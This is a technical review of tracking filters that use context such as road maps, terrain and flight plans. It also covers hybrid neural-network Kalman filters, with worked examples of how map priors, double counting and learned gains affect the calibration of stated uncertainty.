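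A tracker estimates a state $x_k$, typically an object's position and velocity at time step $k$, from the measurements $z_1, \dots, z_k$ received so far. The Bayes filter keeps a probability distribution over the state and repeats two steps. The prediction step moves the distribution forward in time using a motion model. The update step then gives more weight to the states that explain the new measurement well. With $c$ as the context, the steps are

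$$p(x_k \mid z_{1:k-1}, c) = \int p(x_k \mid x_{k-1}, c)\; p(x_{k-1} \mid z_{1:k-1}, c)\, dx_{k-1}$$

$$p(x_k \mid z_{1:k}, c) \propto p(z_k \mid x_k, c)\; p(x_k \mid z_{1:k-1}, c)$$

The Kalman filter is the special case with linear equations and Gaussian noise. Suppose the state evolves as $x_k = F x_{k-1} + w$, where the process noise $w$ has covariance $Q$ and represents unpredictable changes such as braking. The sensor measures $z_k = H x_k + v$, where the noise $v$ has covariance $R$. The prediction and its covariance are

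$$\bar{x}_k = F \hat{x}_{k-1}, \qquad \bar{P}_k = F P_{k-1} F^{\top} + Q$$

and the update is

$$S_k = H \bar{P}_k H^{\top} + R, \qquad K_k = \bar{P}_k H^{\top} S_k^{-1}$$

$$\hat{x}_k = \bar{x}_k + K_k (z_k - H\bar{x}_k), \qquad P_k = (I - K_k H)\bar{P}_k$$

The innovation, $z_k - H\bar{x}_k$, is the difference between the measurement and its prediction, and $S_k$ is the innovation's expected covariance. The gain $K_k$ determines how far the innovation moves the estimate.

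Simon (2010), in *Kalman Filtering With State Constraints*, notes that for linear systems the Kalman filter has the lowest error variance of any estimator if the noise is Gaussian, and of any linear estimator if it is not. Both results assume a correct model. The equations for $P_k$ do not contain the measurements, so the filter's uncertainty is the same whether the measurements fit the model or contradict it. A map that reduces $P_k$ therefore does so even when the vehicle is far from the mapped road.

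### Where context enters

Context can change the motion model. An aircraft flying at 200 metres per second and turning at 3 degrees per second will be about 520 m from its straight-line prediction after 10 seconds. A tracker without the flight plan needs a large process noise $Q$ along the whole route, because such a turn could start at any time. A tracker with the plan can predict the turn at the right waypoint and use a small $Q$ elsewhere. Its predictions are sharper, and they stay calibrated as long as the pilot follows the plan. Similarly, a tracker with a road map can use a smaller $Q$ across the road than along it, because a car's motion varies much less in that direction.

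Terrain affects whether the sensor detects the object at all. Let $P_D(x)$ be the probability of detecting an object in state $x$. When a scan finds nothing, the update is

$$p(x \mid \text{no detection}) \propto \bigl(1 - P_D(x)\bigr)\, p(x)$$

Suppose a vehicle is equally likely to be in a valley hidden from the radar or on open ground, where the radar detects it 90% of the time. After one empty scan, the probability that it is in the valley is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) = 91%, and after two it is 99%. A tracker that assumed the same detection probability everywhere would stay at 50%. Earlier road-constrained tracking had ignored missed detections caused by terrain, so Pannetier, Nimier and Rombaut (2006), in *Multiple ground targets tracking using negative information*, proposed using missed detections this way for vehicles on roads.

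Context also affects data association, the matching of detections to tracks. A tracker usually considers only detections inside a gate, a region around the predicted measurement whose size depends on $S_k$. If a road map reduces the cross-road prediction error from 10 m to 3 m and the sensor's own error is 10 m, the gate becomes 26% narrower, so fewer false detections fall inside it. But a narrower gate can exclude the true detection of a vehicle that has left the road.

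### Projection and pseudo-measurements

The simplest road constraint is a straight line. *Fusion of Tracks with Road Constraints* (Yang and Blasch, 2008) describes a road by a unit vector $n$ perpendicular to it and its distance $r$ from the origin. A vehicle on the road has a position $p$ and velocity $v$ that satisfy $n^{\top}p = r$ and $n^{\top}v = 0$. These two conditions can be written as $Dx = d$, where the state $x$ contains $p$ and $v$.

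Simon and Chia (2002), in *Kalman Filtering with State Equality Constraints*, developed a method that runs an ordinary Kalman filter and then moves each estimate onto the constraint. The constrained estimate is the point on the road that minimises $(x-\hat{x})^{\top}W(x-\hat{x})$, where $W$ is a weighting matrix. With $W = P^{-1}$, the result is

$$\tilde{x} = \hat{x} - P D^{\top}(D P D^{\top})^{-1}(D\hat{x} - d)$$

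$$\tilde{P} = P - P D^{\top}(D P D^{\top})^{-1} D P$$

Yang and Blasch report that this choice of $W$ gives the smallest error covariance of any projection of this type.

The projection can also improve the estimate along the road. Suppose a radar measures distance well and direction poorly, and the road runs diagonally to its beam. Errors along and across the road might then each be 10 m with a correlation of 0.8. If the estimate is 5 m off the road, the projection moves it 5 m across and 4 m along, and reduces the along-road error from 10 m to 6 m.

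After the projection, the stated cross-road variance is exactly zero, which is wrong for any real road because roads have width and maps have errors. The designer can instead treat the constraint as a pseudo-measurement, an artificial measurement of $Dx$ with value $d$ and error covariance $R_c$. Setting $R_c$ to zero gives the projection above, though it can cause numerical problems. A positive $R_c$ lets the designer specify how closely vehicles follow the mapped line.

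*Mathematically Equivalent Approaches for Equality Constrained Kalman Filtering* (2009) proves that pseudo-measurements and two other methods are special cases of projection. According to Simon, all the usual approaches give the same optimal estimate when the system and the constraints are linear. If either is nonlinear, they give different results, which are generally not optimal.

Roads curve, but digital maps usually store them as a series of points. On a bend with a radius of 200 m and points 100 m apart, a straight line between two points is up to 6.4 m from the road. Yang and Blasch developed an iterative method for projecting onto curves, and in their simulations it did better than using a series of straight lines when the map points were far apart. They warn that a constraint becomes less useful once its error exceeds that of the sensor.

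A pseudo-measurement with a realistic $R_c$ can still cause overconfidence if the tracker applies it at every scan. The Kalman filter assumes that errors at different times are independent, but a vehicle driving 3 m to the right of the mapped line will probably still be there at the next scan. Suppose $R_c$ corresponds to an error of 3 m, the sensor error is 10 m, and the vehicle's offset stays constant. After 25 scans, a filter with no process noise would compute a cross-road error below 0.6 m, while the true error would typically be 2.8 m. The tracker can avoid this by adding the offset to the state and applying the 3 m prior only once, when the track begins.

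Yang and Blasch compare two architectures that differ in whether they feed the constrained estimate back to the tracker. In a closed loop, the constrained estimate replaces the tracker's own, which keeps the next prediction close to the road. In an open loop, the tracker continues unconstrained and a separate module applies the map. They used the open loop in their simulations because it works with existing trackers and switches easily between on-road and off-road operation. The open loop also keeps an estimate unaffected by map errors, which can be used to check the map.

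### Motion models for road networks

One straight line can't describe a junction. The interacting multiple model (IMM) estimator runs several motion models in parallel, each with its own filter, and updates the probability $\mu_j$ that model $j$ is the right one:

$$\mu_j(k) \propto \Lambda_j(k) \sum_i \pi_{ij}\, \mu_i(k-1)$$

Here $\pi_{ij}$ is the probability of switching from model $i$ to model $j$ between scans, and $\Lambda_j$ is the likelihood of the new measurement under model $j$. Before each prediction, the estimator blends the filters' estimates according to these probabilities.

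Kirubarajan and colleagues (2000), in *Ground target tracking with variable structure IMM estimator*, used a map to change the set of models as the vehicle moves. At a junction, for example, such a tracker can add a model for each road that leaves it, then drop those that no longer apply. The team designed the estimator to track groups of vehicles using an airborne radar that detects moving objects. Their scenario included roads that branch, merge and cross, terrain that sometimes hides the vehicles, and travel across open fields.

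Suppose a vehicle has passed a fork and the two roads are now 20 m apart. The vehicle is equally likely to be on either road, vehicles keep within about 3 m of the road's centre, and the sensor error is 10 m. A measurement between the roads, 4 m from road A and 16 m from road B, is three times as likely if the vehicle is on road A as if it is on road B, so the probability of road A rises to 75%. A single Gaussian would put the estimate 4.9 m from road A, where there is probably no vehicle, with a stated error of 8.4 m. A downstream system that must choose which road to watch should receive the two hypotheses separately.

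In *Road-map assisted ground moving target tracking*, Ulmke and Koch (2006) developed a Bayesian method that uses road maps and terrain and is particularly suited to winding roads. They aimed to make tracks more accurate and continuous where there are many vehicles, many false detections and poor visibility. Continuity matters because a tracker that loses a vehicle behind a hill may start a new track for the same vehicle when it reappears.

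Yang and Blasch cite earlier work in which IMM trackers with road maps sometimes did no better than those without, particularly when the time between measurements was long. This may be because a vehicle can pass several junctions between scans, so the tracker has to consider many routes and its assumptions about switching matter more.

### Flight plans and destinations

A flight plan also says where a track should end. A tracker can treat the destination $d$ as information about every state before arrival. For a time $t$ after the latest measurement, Bayes' theorem gives

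$$p(x_t \mid z_{1:k}, d) \propto p(x_t \mid z_{1:k})\; p(d \mid x_t)$$

The last factor is the probability of reaching the destination at the planned time from state $x_t$.

Suppose an aircraft leaves radar coverage 60 minutes before landing. Without a destination, its sideways drift is a random walk whose variance grows at a constant rate $q$, so that the error reaches 30 km after an hour. If the destination and the arrival time $T$ are certain, the variance after $t$ minutes is $q\,t(T-t)/T$ instead of $q\,t$. The error is then largest halfway through the flight and falls to zero at the destination:

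| Minutes after last measurement | Error without destination | Error with destination |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21 km | 15 km |
| 50 | 27 km | 11 km |
| 60 | 30 km | 0 km |

This information is most useful for forecasting and during gaps in coverage. It adds very little to the estimate of the current position when the radar has just measured it.

Pilots sometimes divert, so a tracker should not treat the planned destination as certain. It can run one filter for each plausible airport and compare how well they predict the measurements. Suppose the tracker uses the flight plan to assign a 95% probability to airport A and 5% to airport B, and the observed track is ten times as likely for an aircraft heading to B as for one heading to A. The probability of A then falls to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.50) = 66%. If the tracker had started with a probability of 100% for A, no radar measurement could have lowered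 it.

Vaci's doctoral thesis, *Context Exploitation in Data Fusion* (2017), presents a related way to predict what a vehicle will do next. Vaci linked places with manoeuvres using a hidden Markov model, which infers unobserved stages of behaviour from a sequence of observations. Vaci then used the results to adjust the switching probabilities of an IMM estimator, so that the tracker assigned a higher probability to turns in places where they are likely.

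### A vehicle that leaves the road

The risk of a road prior is easiest to see in one dimension, the distance from the road's centre. Suppose a sensor has a cross-road error of 10 m, and the map implies that vehicles stay within about 3 m of the centre (both are standard deviations). Combining them gives a fused error of

$$\left(\frac{1}{10^2} + \frac{1}{3^2}\right)^{-1/2} \approx 2.9 \text{ m}$$

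For vehicles on the road, the map reduces the error by 71%, but the gain depends on the sensor. If the sensor's error were 1 m, the same map would reduce it by only 5%, to 0.95 m.

Suppose a vehicle is driving through a field 30 m from the road's centre, and the sensor happens to measure its position exactly. The road prior has about 11 times the weight of the measurement, so the fused estimate is 2.5 m from the road's centre and 27.5 m from the vehicle. This error is 9.6 times the stated standard deviation. If the stated distribution were right, an error this large would occur about once in $10^{21}$ cases.

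One response is to make the road prior much wider. With a prior of 30 m, the estimate would be close to the vehicle, but the stated error would be 9.5 m for every vehicle, so the map would be almost useless. A better response is to add a hypothesis that the vehicle is off the road. Give this hypothesis a prior probability of 5% and a spread of 50 m around the road. The two hypotheses predict measurements with variances of $3^2 + 10^2 = 109$ and $50^2 + 10^2 = 2600$, so after a measurement at 30 m the probability that the vehicle is off the road is

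$$\frac{0.05\, N(30; 0, 2600)}{0.05\, N(30; 0, 2600) + 0.95\, N(30; 0, 109)} \approx 36\%$$

where $N(30; 0, s)$ is the density at 30 of a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $s$.

| Tracker | Estimated distance from road | Stated error | Actual error | Actual error in stated standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor only | 30 m | 10 m | 0 m | 0 |
| Road prior of 3 m | 2.5 m | 2.9 m | 27.5 m | 9.6 |
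| Road prior of 30 m | 27 m | 9.5 m | 3 m | 0.3 |
| Road prior of 3 m, plus off-road hypothesis | 12 m | 14.1 m | 18 m | 1.3 |

The last row summarises both hypotheses with one mean and one standard deviation. The estimate is still poor, but the standard deviation now shows that it is very uncertain. A second measurement at 30 m, with the vehicle still at the same distance, would raise the off-road probability to 93%. Including the off-road hypothesis has little effect when the vehicle is on the road. After a measurement exactly at the road's centre, the off-road probability is 1%, and the stated error is 3.0 m instead of 2.9 m.

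The 5% prior is also context, and it can be wrong. With a prior of 1%, the first measurement would raise the off-road probability to only 10%. Designers should base the prior on how often vehicles leave the road in the area where the tracker will operate.

### Consistency tests

Engineers call a filter consistent when its errors match its stated covariance. The usual test is the normalised estimation error squared (NEES), the same kind of check that ModTrack applies to its covariances:

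$$\mathrm{NEES}_k = (x_k - \hat{x}_k)^{\top} P_k^{-1} (x_k - \hat{x}_k)$$

For a consistent filter with Gaussian errors, the NEES follows a chi-squared distribution whose average equals the number of quantities in the state. With a four-dimensional state, the average NEES across 50 independent simulations at a given time should fall between 3.25 and 4.82 with 95% probability. For the vehicle in the field, the NEES with only the 3 m road prior is 92, when it should average 1.

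The NEES requires the true state, which is available in simulations and on test ranges but rarely in operation. The normalised innovation squared (NIS) needs only the measurements:

$$\mathrm{NIS}_k = (z_k - H\bar{x}_k)^{\top} S_k^{-1} (z_k - H\bar{x}_k)$$

The average NIS should equal the number of quantities measured. In the same example, the NIS is $30^2/109 = 8.3$, which a consistent filter would exceed only 0.4% of the time. An operator could therefore notice the problem without knowing the vehicle's true position. However, many trackers also use the NIS for gating, which means they discard measurements whose NIS is above a threshold. A gate that admits 99% of valid measurements in one dimension has a threshold of 6.6, so the tracker would discard this measurement and keep predicting that the vehicle is on the road. A test that included only accepted measurements would then not reveal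 the problem.

The NIS can also miss smaller errors. Suppose the map is shifted sideways by 6 m, and vehicles drive exactly along the true centre of the road. The tracker measures each vehicle once with the 10 m sensor and applies the 3 m road prior. The average NEES is 3.8, which shows overconfidence, but the average NIS is only 1.25 because the sensor noise hides most of the map error. With 50 vehicles, the average NIS of a consistent filter would fall between 0.65 and 1.43 in 95% of experiments, so the test would often fail to detect the shift. The average innovation would show the shift more clearly, because it should be close to zero but would be about 6 m here, more than four times its standard error.

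In this example, the wrong map improves the position estimates but makes the stated uncertainty worse. The typical error is 5.6 m, compared with 10 m for the sensor alone, but the tracker's estimate of that error is 2.9 m. Researchers who measured only position error would conclude that the map helped.

### Tracks that share a map

Large surveillance systems often combine finished tracks instead of raw measurements, because limited bandwidth and delays can make it impractical to send every measurement to one place. If the errors in tracks $a$ and $b$ are independent, the fused covariance is given by

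$$P^{-1} = P_a^{-1} + P_b^{-1}$$

The errors of two trackers are usually not independent. The trackers may use the same map or motion model, or have received some of the same earlier data. In a network, one station's estimate can also reach another by several routes, and each copy can be mistaken for new evidence.

Suppose several trackers each measure the same vehicle once with a 10 m sensor and combine the measurement with the same 3 m road prior. Each states an error of 2.9 m, correctly. If a fusion centre treats their tracks as independent, it counts the road prior once for each tracker:

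| Trackers | Stated error if treated as independent | Actual error | Coverage of 95% intervals | Error if the prior is counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 m | 2.9 m | 95% | 2.9 m |
| 2 | 2.0 m | 2.8 m | 84% | 2.8 m |
| 5 | 1.3 m | 2.8 m | 64% | 2.5 m |
| 10 | 0.9 m | 2.8 m | 48% | 2.2 m |

The actual error hardly changes because all the trackers pull their estimates towards the same line. The same double counting can occur when a classifier and a location prior both use the location. If the fusion centre knows the shared prior's covariance $P_0$, it can subtract $P_0^{-1}$ once for every tracker after the first. It must also correct the fused estimate for the repeated use of the prior. The last column shows the results after both corrections.

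Often nobody knows exactly what the tracks share. Covariance intersection, a method that Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced in 1997, works without this knowledge. It uses a weighted average of the inverse covariances:

$$P^{-1} = \omega P_a^{-1} + (1-\omega) P_b^{-1}$$

$$\hat{x} = P\bigl(\omega P_a^{-1}\hat{x}_a + (1-\omega) P_b^{-1}\hat{x}_b\bigr)$$

The weight $\omega$ lies between 0 and 1, and designers usually choose it to make $P$ as small as possible. If neither input track understates its uncertainty, the fused track doesn't either, however the input errors are correlated.

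The drawback of covariance intersection is a wider estimate. For the trackers above, it gives an error of 2.9 m however many tracks it combines. This is close to the actual error, but with ten trackers a system could reach 2.2 m by counting the prior once. The loss is greater when the errors are independent. Two independent tracks with errors of 10 m should give a fused error of 7.1 m, but covariance intersection still gives 10 m.

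Covariance intersection does better when the tracks are accurate in different directions. If one track has an error of 2 m east-west and 10 m north-south, and the other has the reverse, covariance intersection gives an error of 2.8 m in both directions. If the tracks were known to be independent, combining them would give 2.0 m.

Covariance intersection cannot correct a wrong map. If two trackers both measure the vehicle in the field at 30 m from the road's centre and use only the 3 m road prior, each estimates that it is 2.5 m from the centre, with a stated error of 2.9 m. Fusing the two estimates gives the same result. The guarantee does not apply because both input tracks already understate their uncertainty. Agreement between trackers that use the same map is therefore weak evidence that the vehicle is on the road.

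### Research on context-enhanced fusion

Researchers including Lauro Snidaro, Jesús García and James Llinas have developed the use of context into a separate field, context-enhanced information fusion. In 2023, *Perspectives on Information Fusion*, the magazine of the International Society of Information Fusion, listed it among the key developments of the society's first 25 years. But in 2017, Vaci, whose thesis Snidaro supervised, described the discovery and use of context as "still largely unexplored". Most work up to then had used fixed spatial information such as road maps, typically as a parameter in the motion or measurement model.

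One chapter of the thesis, based on a 2015 paper with Snidaro, García and others, proposes an architecture for context that changes while the system is running. Intermediary software passes information from the context sources to the fusion system, which adjusts its parameters in response.

In another chapter, Vaci added road information to a particle filter, which represents the distribution with many weighted samples. The filter multiplied each sample's weight by a "likelihood mask", a function that is high on the road and low elsewhere. In Vaci's simulations, this reduced the track's uncertainty and improved its consistency compared with an ordinary particle filter.

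The form of such a mask affects calibration. A mask with only ones and zeros can be applied at every scan without double counting, because multiplying a weight by one changes nothing, but it gives zero weight to any position off the road. A graded mask gives off-road positions some weight, but each time it is applied it narrows the distribution around the centre line, as repeated pseudo-measurements do.

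The main gains these studies report are not direct evidence of better calibration. Simon and Chia found that constraints significantly improved prediction accuracy in a vehicle-tracking example, and Ulmke and Koch aimed for better track quality and continuity. Vaci's lower uncertainty is a gain in sharpness, which is useful only if the errors fall to match. A simulation in which every vehicle stays on the mapped road cannot show what happens when the map is wrong. To test this, researchers would need to shift or remove roads on the map, or let vehicles leave the roads, and then report the NEES or coverage separately for the affected vehicles, because an average over all traffic would hide the errors.

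## Filters that combine neural networks with explicit models

Engineers can write exact equations for how a radar converts a position into a range and an angle, but not for how a driver will brake or how gusts will push a drone. A hybrid filter uses equations for the well-understood parts of a tracking problem and a neural network for the rest. In CalibTrack, the network supplies the noise covariance of each measurement. In other filters, it might supply the Kalman gain, a correction to the motion model, or a score for how well a detection matches a track.

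When a neural network replaces part of a filter, the remaining equations are still context, but their effect on the stated uncertainty is not obvious. In a Kalman filter, the gain, noise settings and covariance depend on one another, so replacing one with a network can make another meaningless.

### KalmanNet and its missing covariance

Guy Revach and colleagues published KalmanNet in 2022 for systems whose equations are only partly known. It starts from the extended Kalman filter (EKF), which handles nonlinear equations by approximating them with straight lines around the current estimate. At each time step, KalmanNet does the following:

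1. It predicts the state and the measurement from approximate motion and sensor equations.
2. A recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, receives the innovation and the latest changes in the estimates and measurements.
3. The network outputs the gain $K_k$.
4. The gain multiplies the innovation and corrects the prediction, as in an ordinary Kalman filter.

An ordinary filter computes the covariance and derives the gain from it. KalmanNet computes the gain directly, without a covariance. Dahan, Revach and colleagues (2023) point out in *Bayesian KalmanNet* that training does not supply one either. The loss is the squared error of the estimates, and the training data contain true states but rarely true covariances.

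The gain alone does not determine the covariance. For a single quantity that the sensor measures directly, $K = \bar{P}/(\bar{P}+R)$, so multiplying $\bar{P}$ and $R$ by the same number leaves the gain unchanged. If $R$ is known, solving for $\bar{P}$ and applying the usual update gives

$$P = K R$$

A gain of 0.5 implies an error of 7.1 m in the estimate if the sensor error is 10 m, and 14.1 m if it is 20 m. KalmanNet could track equally well in either case without anyone knowing the sensor error.

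Dahan and colleagues give the general version, which first recovers the covariance of the prediction:

$$\bar{P} = (I - KH)^{-1} K R H (H^{\top}H)^{-1}$$

The inverse of $H^{\top}H$ exists only if the measurements determine every part of the state. If a sensor measures position alone, the method can recover the error in position but not in velocity.

The formula also assumes that the learned gain is optimal. Suppose the network has learned a gain of 0.5 from ordinary driving, where the prediction and the sensor each have an error of 10 m. A vehicle then manoeuvres in an unfamiliar way and the prediction error rises to 20 m, but the gain stays at 0.5. The formula still gives an error of 7.1 m, while the actual error is 11.2 m. A network that adjusts its gain too slowly therefore also understates its error.

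Extracting uncertainty takes more explicit knowledge than estimating the state. Dahan and colleagues compared what several designs require. Split-KalmanNet learns the covariance of the prediction as an intermediate step towards the Kalman gain. The recurrent Kalman network uses no explicit model and outputs a variance directly.

| Method | Needed to estimate the state | Needed to state its error |
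|---|---|---|
| Recurrent Kalman network | No equations | No equations |
| KalmanNet | Approximate motion and sensor equations | Approximate motion equation, exact sensor equation, sensor noise |
| Split-KalmanNet | Approximate motion and sensor equations | Approximate motion equation, exact sensor equation |
| Bayesian KalmanNet | Approximate motion and sensor equations | The same approximate equations |
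| EKF | Exact equations and both noise covariances | The same |

### Bayesian KalmanNet

Dahan and colleagues designed Bayesian KalmanNet to avoid the extra requirements. It uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons, to create 20 versions of the gain network. Each version produces its own gain and estimate. The filter reports the mean of these estimates, with their covariance as its uncertainty.

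This resembles a deep ensemble whose networks don't predict variances, so the stated uncertainty comes only from differences between their estimates. All 20 versions receive the same noisy measurement, so an error in it tends to push their estimates in the same direction. Dahan and colleagues say the spread covers both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If it does, that depends heavily on training, which penalises the gap between the stated variance and the squared error.

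On its own, that penalty favours overconfidence when errors are Gaussian. It uses the absolute gap between the stated variance and the squared error, which is smallest on average when the stated variance equals the median squared error. For Gaussian errors, that median is only 45% of the mean.

The team tested the filters on three simulated systems, deliberately giving them wrong explicit knowledge. In some tests, the process noise $Q$ or the sensor noise $R$ was 100 times larger than the filter's setting. In another, the objects accelerated while the filter's equations assumed constant velocity. The team judged consistency by the average NEES, which is ideally 1.

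On a simple linear system with the wrong $Q$, the ordinary KalmanNet, with its covariance recovered from the gain, was the best calibrated. Bayesian KalmanNet was slightly overconfident, and the EKF and the recurrent Kalman network were much more overconfident. With the wrong $R$, Bayesian KalmanNet did best and KalmanNet was no better than the EKF. One would expect KalmanNet's result from the formula $P = KR$, because an $R$ that is 100 times too small makes the stated variance 100 times too small.

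The second system was a pendulum. The sensor did not measure its speed, so the team left out the ordinary KalmanNet. These were the results at one noise level with the wrong $R$:

| Method | Mean squared error | Logarithm of average NEES |
|---|---|---|
| EKF | 245 | 4.12 |
| Split-KalmanNet | 0.176 | 1.25 |
| Recurrent Kalman network | 0.167 | 0.22 |
| Bayesian KalmanNet | 0.118 | −0.08 |

Bayesian KalmanNet was the most accurate, but its lead in calibration is less certain. The ideal average NEES is 1 (a logarithm of 0) only if the NEES is divided by the number of quantities in the state, and the printed formula omits this division. If the code also omits it, the ideal average is 2, and the recurrent Kalman network comes closer to that than Bayesian KalmanNet does. The recurrent Kalman network also had the most accurate covariance on the pendulum with the wrong $Q$, so explicit equations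 did not always help.

The third system was a vehicle moving in a plane. With the wrong $Q$, every method was overconfident, though the hybrids were less so than the others. When the vehicle accelerated but the equations assumed constant velocity, Bayesian KalmanNet had the best estimates and the best calibration, and the recurrent Kalman network did worst. This is the strongest evidence in the study for combining the two approaches, because the approximate equations helped even though they were wrong. Dahan and colleagues conclude that no method was best throughout. Running 20 networks in sequence took 105 milliseconds on the linear system, compared with about 5 for KalmanNet.

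### The untuned-baseline objection

In these tests the EKF's noise settings were wrong by a factor of 100 and it had no way to correct them, while the networks learned from 300 example trajectories. Greenberg, Yannay and Mannor argue in *Optimization or Architecture* (2023) that such comparisons cannot show whether a network is useful. They list ten studies, including the original KalmanNet paper, that compared a trained network with a Kalman filter whose settings had not been optimised to a similar extent.

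They found the problem in their own work. They had built a neural filter for a Doppler radar, which measures a target's position and the speed at which it approaches or recedes. The neural filter beat a standard Kalman filter. They then chose the Kalman filter's $Q$ and $R$ by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks. The tuned Kalman filter beat the neural one, and also did better on targets that accelerated more or less than those in the training data. *The Fragility of Noise Estimation in Kalman Filter* (2021) had already proposed this tuning method and made the same complaint about baselines.

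Tuning the noise settings helps even when the training data contain the true states and engineers can measure the noise directly, because the true noise values are the best settings only if the rest of the model is right. To use a Doppler speed, for example, the filter needs the direction to the target, of which it has only a rough estimate. For a fast target, a small error in direction causes a large error in the expected speed, so the speed measurement is less useful than it would be if sensor noise were the only source of error. In a simplified version of the problem, tuning raised the Doppler noise setting about 13-fold relative to the position noise, and the mean squared error fell by 44%.

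Tuning improved accuracy in all 20 combinations of radar scenario and filter type that Greenberg and colleagues tried. It also reduced the mean squared error by 18% for pedestrians in video and by 10% for a simulated car with a laser scanner. Even a filter given the exact radar noise did worse than a tuned one, with a mean squared error of 139 compared with 118 in the most realistic scenario.

The objection clearly applies to part of the Bayesian KalmanNet study. In the linear test, the EKF was overconfident because it was set to use the wrong $Q$. A Kalman filter with the right $Q$ would have been optimal, and anyone could have estimated $Q$ from the training trajectories.

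Greenberg and colleagues say they object to unfair comparisons, not to neural filters. The network that lost was their own design, not KalmanNet. Tuning reduced the standard filter's mean squared error by only 6% in the realistic scenario, from 126 to 119, so the neural filter's original lead was even smaller. Closing such a small gap doesn't show that tuning would close a much larger one. A tuned filter also uses the same $Q$ and $R$ in every situation, whereas a network can react differently to a turn and a straight road.

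The proposed remedy is incomplete for calibration. Greenberg and colleagues tuned for squared error and did not measure consistency. In the simplified radar problem, multiplying all of $R$ by about three left the results indistinguishable, although it would roughly triple the stated variances. A Kalman filter tuned only for accuracy can therefore lose its calibration for the same reason that KalmanNet has no covariance. Tuning with the NLL would avoid this because the NLL also depends on the covariance, so a fair test of a hybrid's uncertainty needs a baseline tuned that way.

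### Tracking many road users

A tracker that follows many objects also has to decide which detection belongs to which object. Wei, Liang and Meyer (2025), in *Bayesian Multiobject Tracking With Neural-Enhanced Motion and Measurement Models*, kept an explicit statistical model for most of this task. It includes the rule that each object produces at most one detection, and probabilities that objects appear, disappear or go undetected. Networks supply three things:

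- The expected motion of each object, given its history and its nearest neighbours.
- An affinity factor, which multiplies the likelihood that a detection belongs to a track, based partly on shape and appearance.
- A factor that adjusts how likely each detection is to be a false alarm.

The data came from nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 driving scenes of about 20 seconds each. With laser and camera data, the tracker scored 77.9 on the dataset's main accuracy measure, which penalises false alarms, missed objects and confused identities. The best competing method in the comparison scored 76.3. On the validation scenes, the tracker scored 75.5 without the networks, 76.6 with the learned motion model, 76.7 with the learned measurement factors and 77.2 with both.

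This comparison is fairer than most because the statistical tracker is otherwise identical. But Wei and colleagues estimated its noise settings from training data, the practice Greenberg and colleagues question, so tuning might account for some of the 1.7 points.

The motion network's one-step predictions for cars had a mean squared error of 0.285, compared with 0.434 for a constant-velocity model. Most of the improvement came from the car's own history, since the error was already 0.299 without information about neighbours. The network had no road map as input, so whatever it learned about lanes and junctions came from the movements of vehicles.

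Wei and colleagues used uncertainty inside the tracker. The score rose from 76.1 to 76.6 when they passed the spread of each object's state through the motion network instead of a single best estimate. However, their main results include no measure of consistency or coverage. Such a measure would be useful because the tracker adds the same process noise to every prediction, whether or not the road is familiar. The association probabilities may also count some evidence twice, because the affinity network receives positions and velocities that the explicit likelihood already uses. The tracker outputs a probability that each object exists, so anyone with the labelled scenes could check the calibration of these probabilities directly.

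### A learned motion model for drones

*Neural Aided Kalman Filtering for UAV State Estimation in Degraded Sensing Environments* (Gupta and Guven, 2026) replaces the entire motion model with a neural network. The network takes two successive radar measurements and the sensor's noise levels, and predicts the drone's position. Its weights are random variables, and the spread of 100 predictions made with different weights gives a covariance. An ordinary Kalman correction then combines the prediction with a measurement.

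The dataset contained more than 5,000 simulated flights, with three levels of radar noise. Some versions were missing a quarter or half of the measurements. The baselines were an EKF and an unscented Kalman filter (UKF), which handles nonlinear equations by passing a few chosen points through them. Gupta and Guven also reported the Mahalanobis distance, whose square is the NEES.

| Radar range error | Position error: EKF | UKF | Hybrid | Mahalanobis measure: EKF | UKF | Hybrid |
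|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.33 m | 0.33 m | 1.05 m | 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 10 m | 5.5 m | 5.8 m | 4.9 m | 10.0 | 12.1 | 5.4 |
| 100 m | 35.2 m | 66.8 m | 8.6 m | 9.4 | 25.2 | 5.7 |

The hybrid's position error was three times that of the classical filters with an accurate radar, but about a quarter of the EKF's with a very noisy one. The calibration figures are harder to interpret because it is unclear from the published table whether the distances are squared. The ideal average is 3 for squared distances and about 1.6 for unsquared ones. Either way, the hybrid was overconfident at the two higher noise levels, though less so than the baselines. Gupta and Guven did not report coverage rates.

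The design may contribute to this overconfidence. In the published equations, the correction step takes its measurement from inputs the network has already used. This double counting makes the covariance too small.

The untuned-baseline objection applies to the large gain in accuracy at high noise, because Gupta and Guven do not explain how they set the baselines' process noise. They suggest that the classical filters could not adapt their process noise as the radar got worse, but process noise describes the drone's motion, which had not changed.

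Another explanation is that the network had learned where the simulated flights take place. This is probable because averaging two range readings with errors of 100 m leaves an error of about 70 m, yet the network without the correction step was off by only 13 m. The classical filters lacked this information, although an engineer could have given it to them as an explicit prior on the flight area. The test flights came from the same simulator and used the same radar position, so the experiment does not show how the network would perform elsewhere.

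### Physics with a learned correction

*Hybrid State Estimation of Uncertain Nonlinear Dynamics Using Neural Processes* (Hunter and Enyioha, 2025) keeps the equations of motion for a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, and trains a network to correct them. The equations predict the drone's motion from its rotor speeds but leave out wind and other disturbances. A neural process, a network that learns a distribution over functions, takes this prediction and the latest data and outputs a mean and a variance for each of 12 quantities, such as velocity and rotation rate.

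The baselines included a deep Kalman filter, in which networks supply the motion and sensor models of a UKF, and a physics-informed network, whose training loss penalises violations of the equations. They also included a UKF with hand-tuned covariances. This partly addresses the objection that the baseline was untuned, though hand-tuning is weaker than optimising the covariances on the training data.

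| Method | Lowest root mean squared error | Lowest NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Neural process with physics | 9.8 | 1.62 |
| Neural process without physics | 19.1 | 1.96 |
| Deep Kalman filter | 8.7 | 1.76 |
| Physics-informed network | 11.5 | 1.90 |
| Hand-tuned UKF | 15.1 | 2.17 |

The equations almost halved the neural process's error, but their effect on the uncertainty is less clear. The NLL of 1.62 includes a conformal correction, which rescales the stated errors using past ones. The version without physics had no such correction, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the equations. The NLL also varied by about 1.5 for several of the baselines, far more than it differed between methods.

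Hunter and Enyioha measured coverage of 80% before the conformal correction and 95% after it, with a target of 95%. But they apparently measured the 95% on the same samples that they used to set the correction, which would make it close to the target by construction. The 80% is for intervals of one standard deviation on either side of the estimate, which should contain only 68% of Gaussian errors, so the original intervals may have been slightly too wide rather than too narrow.

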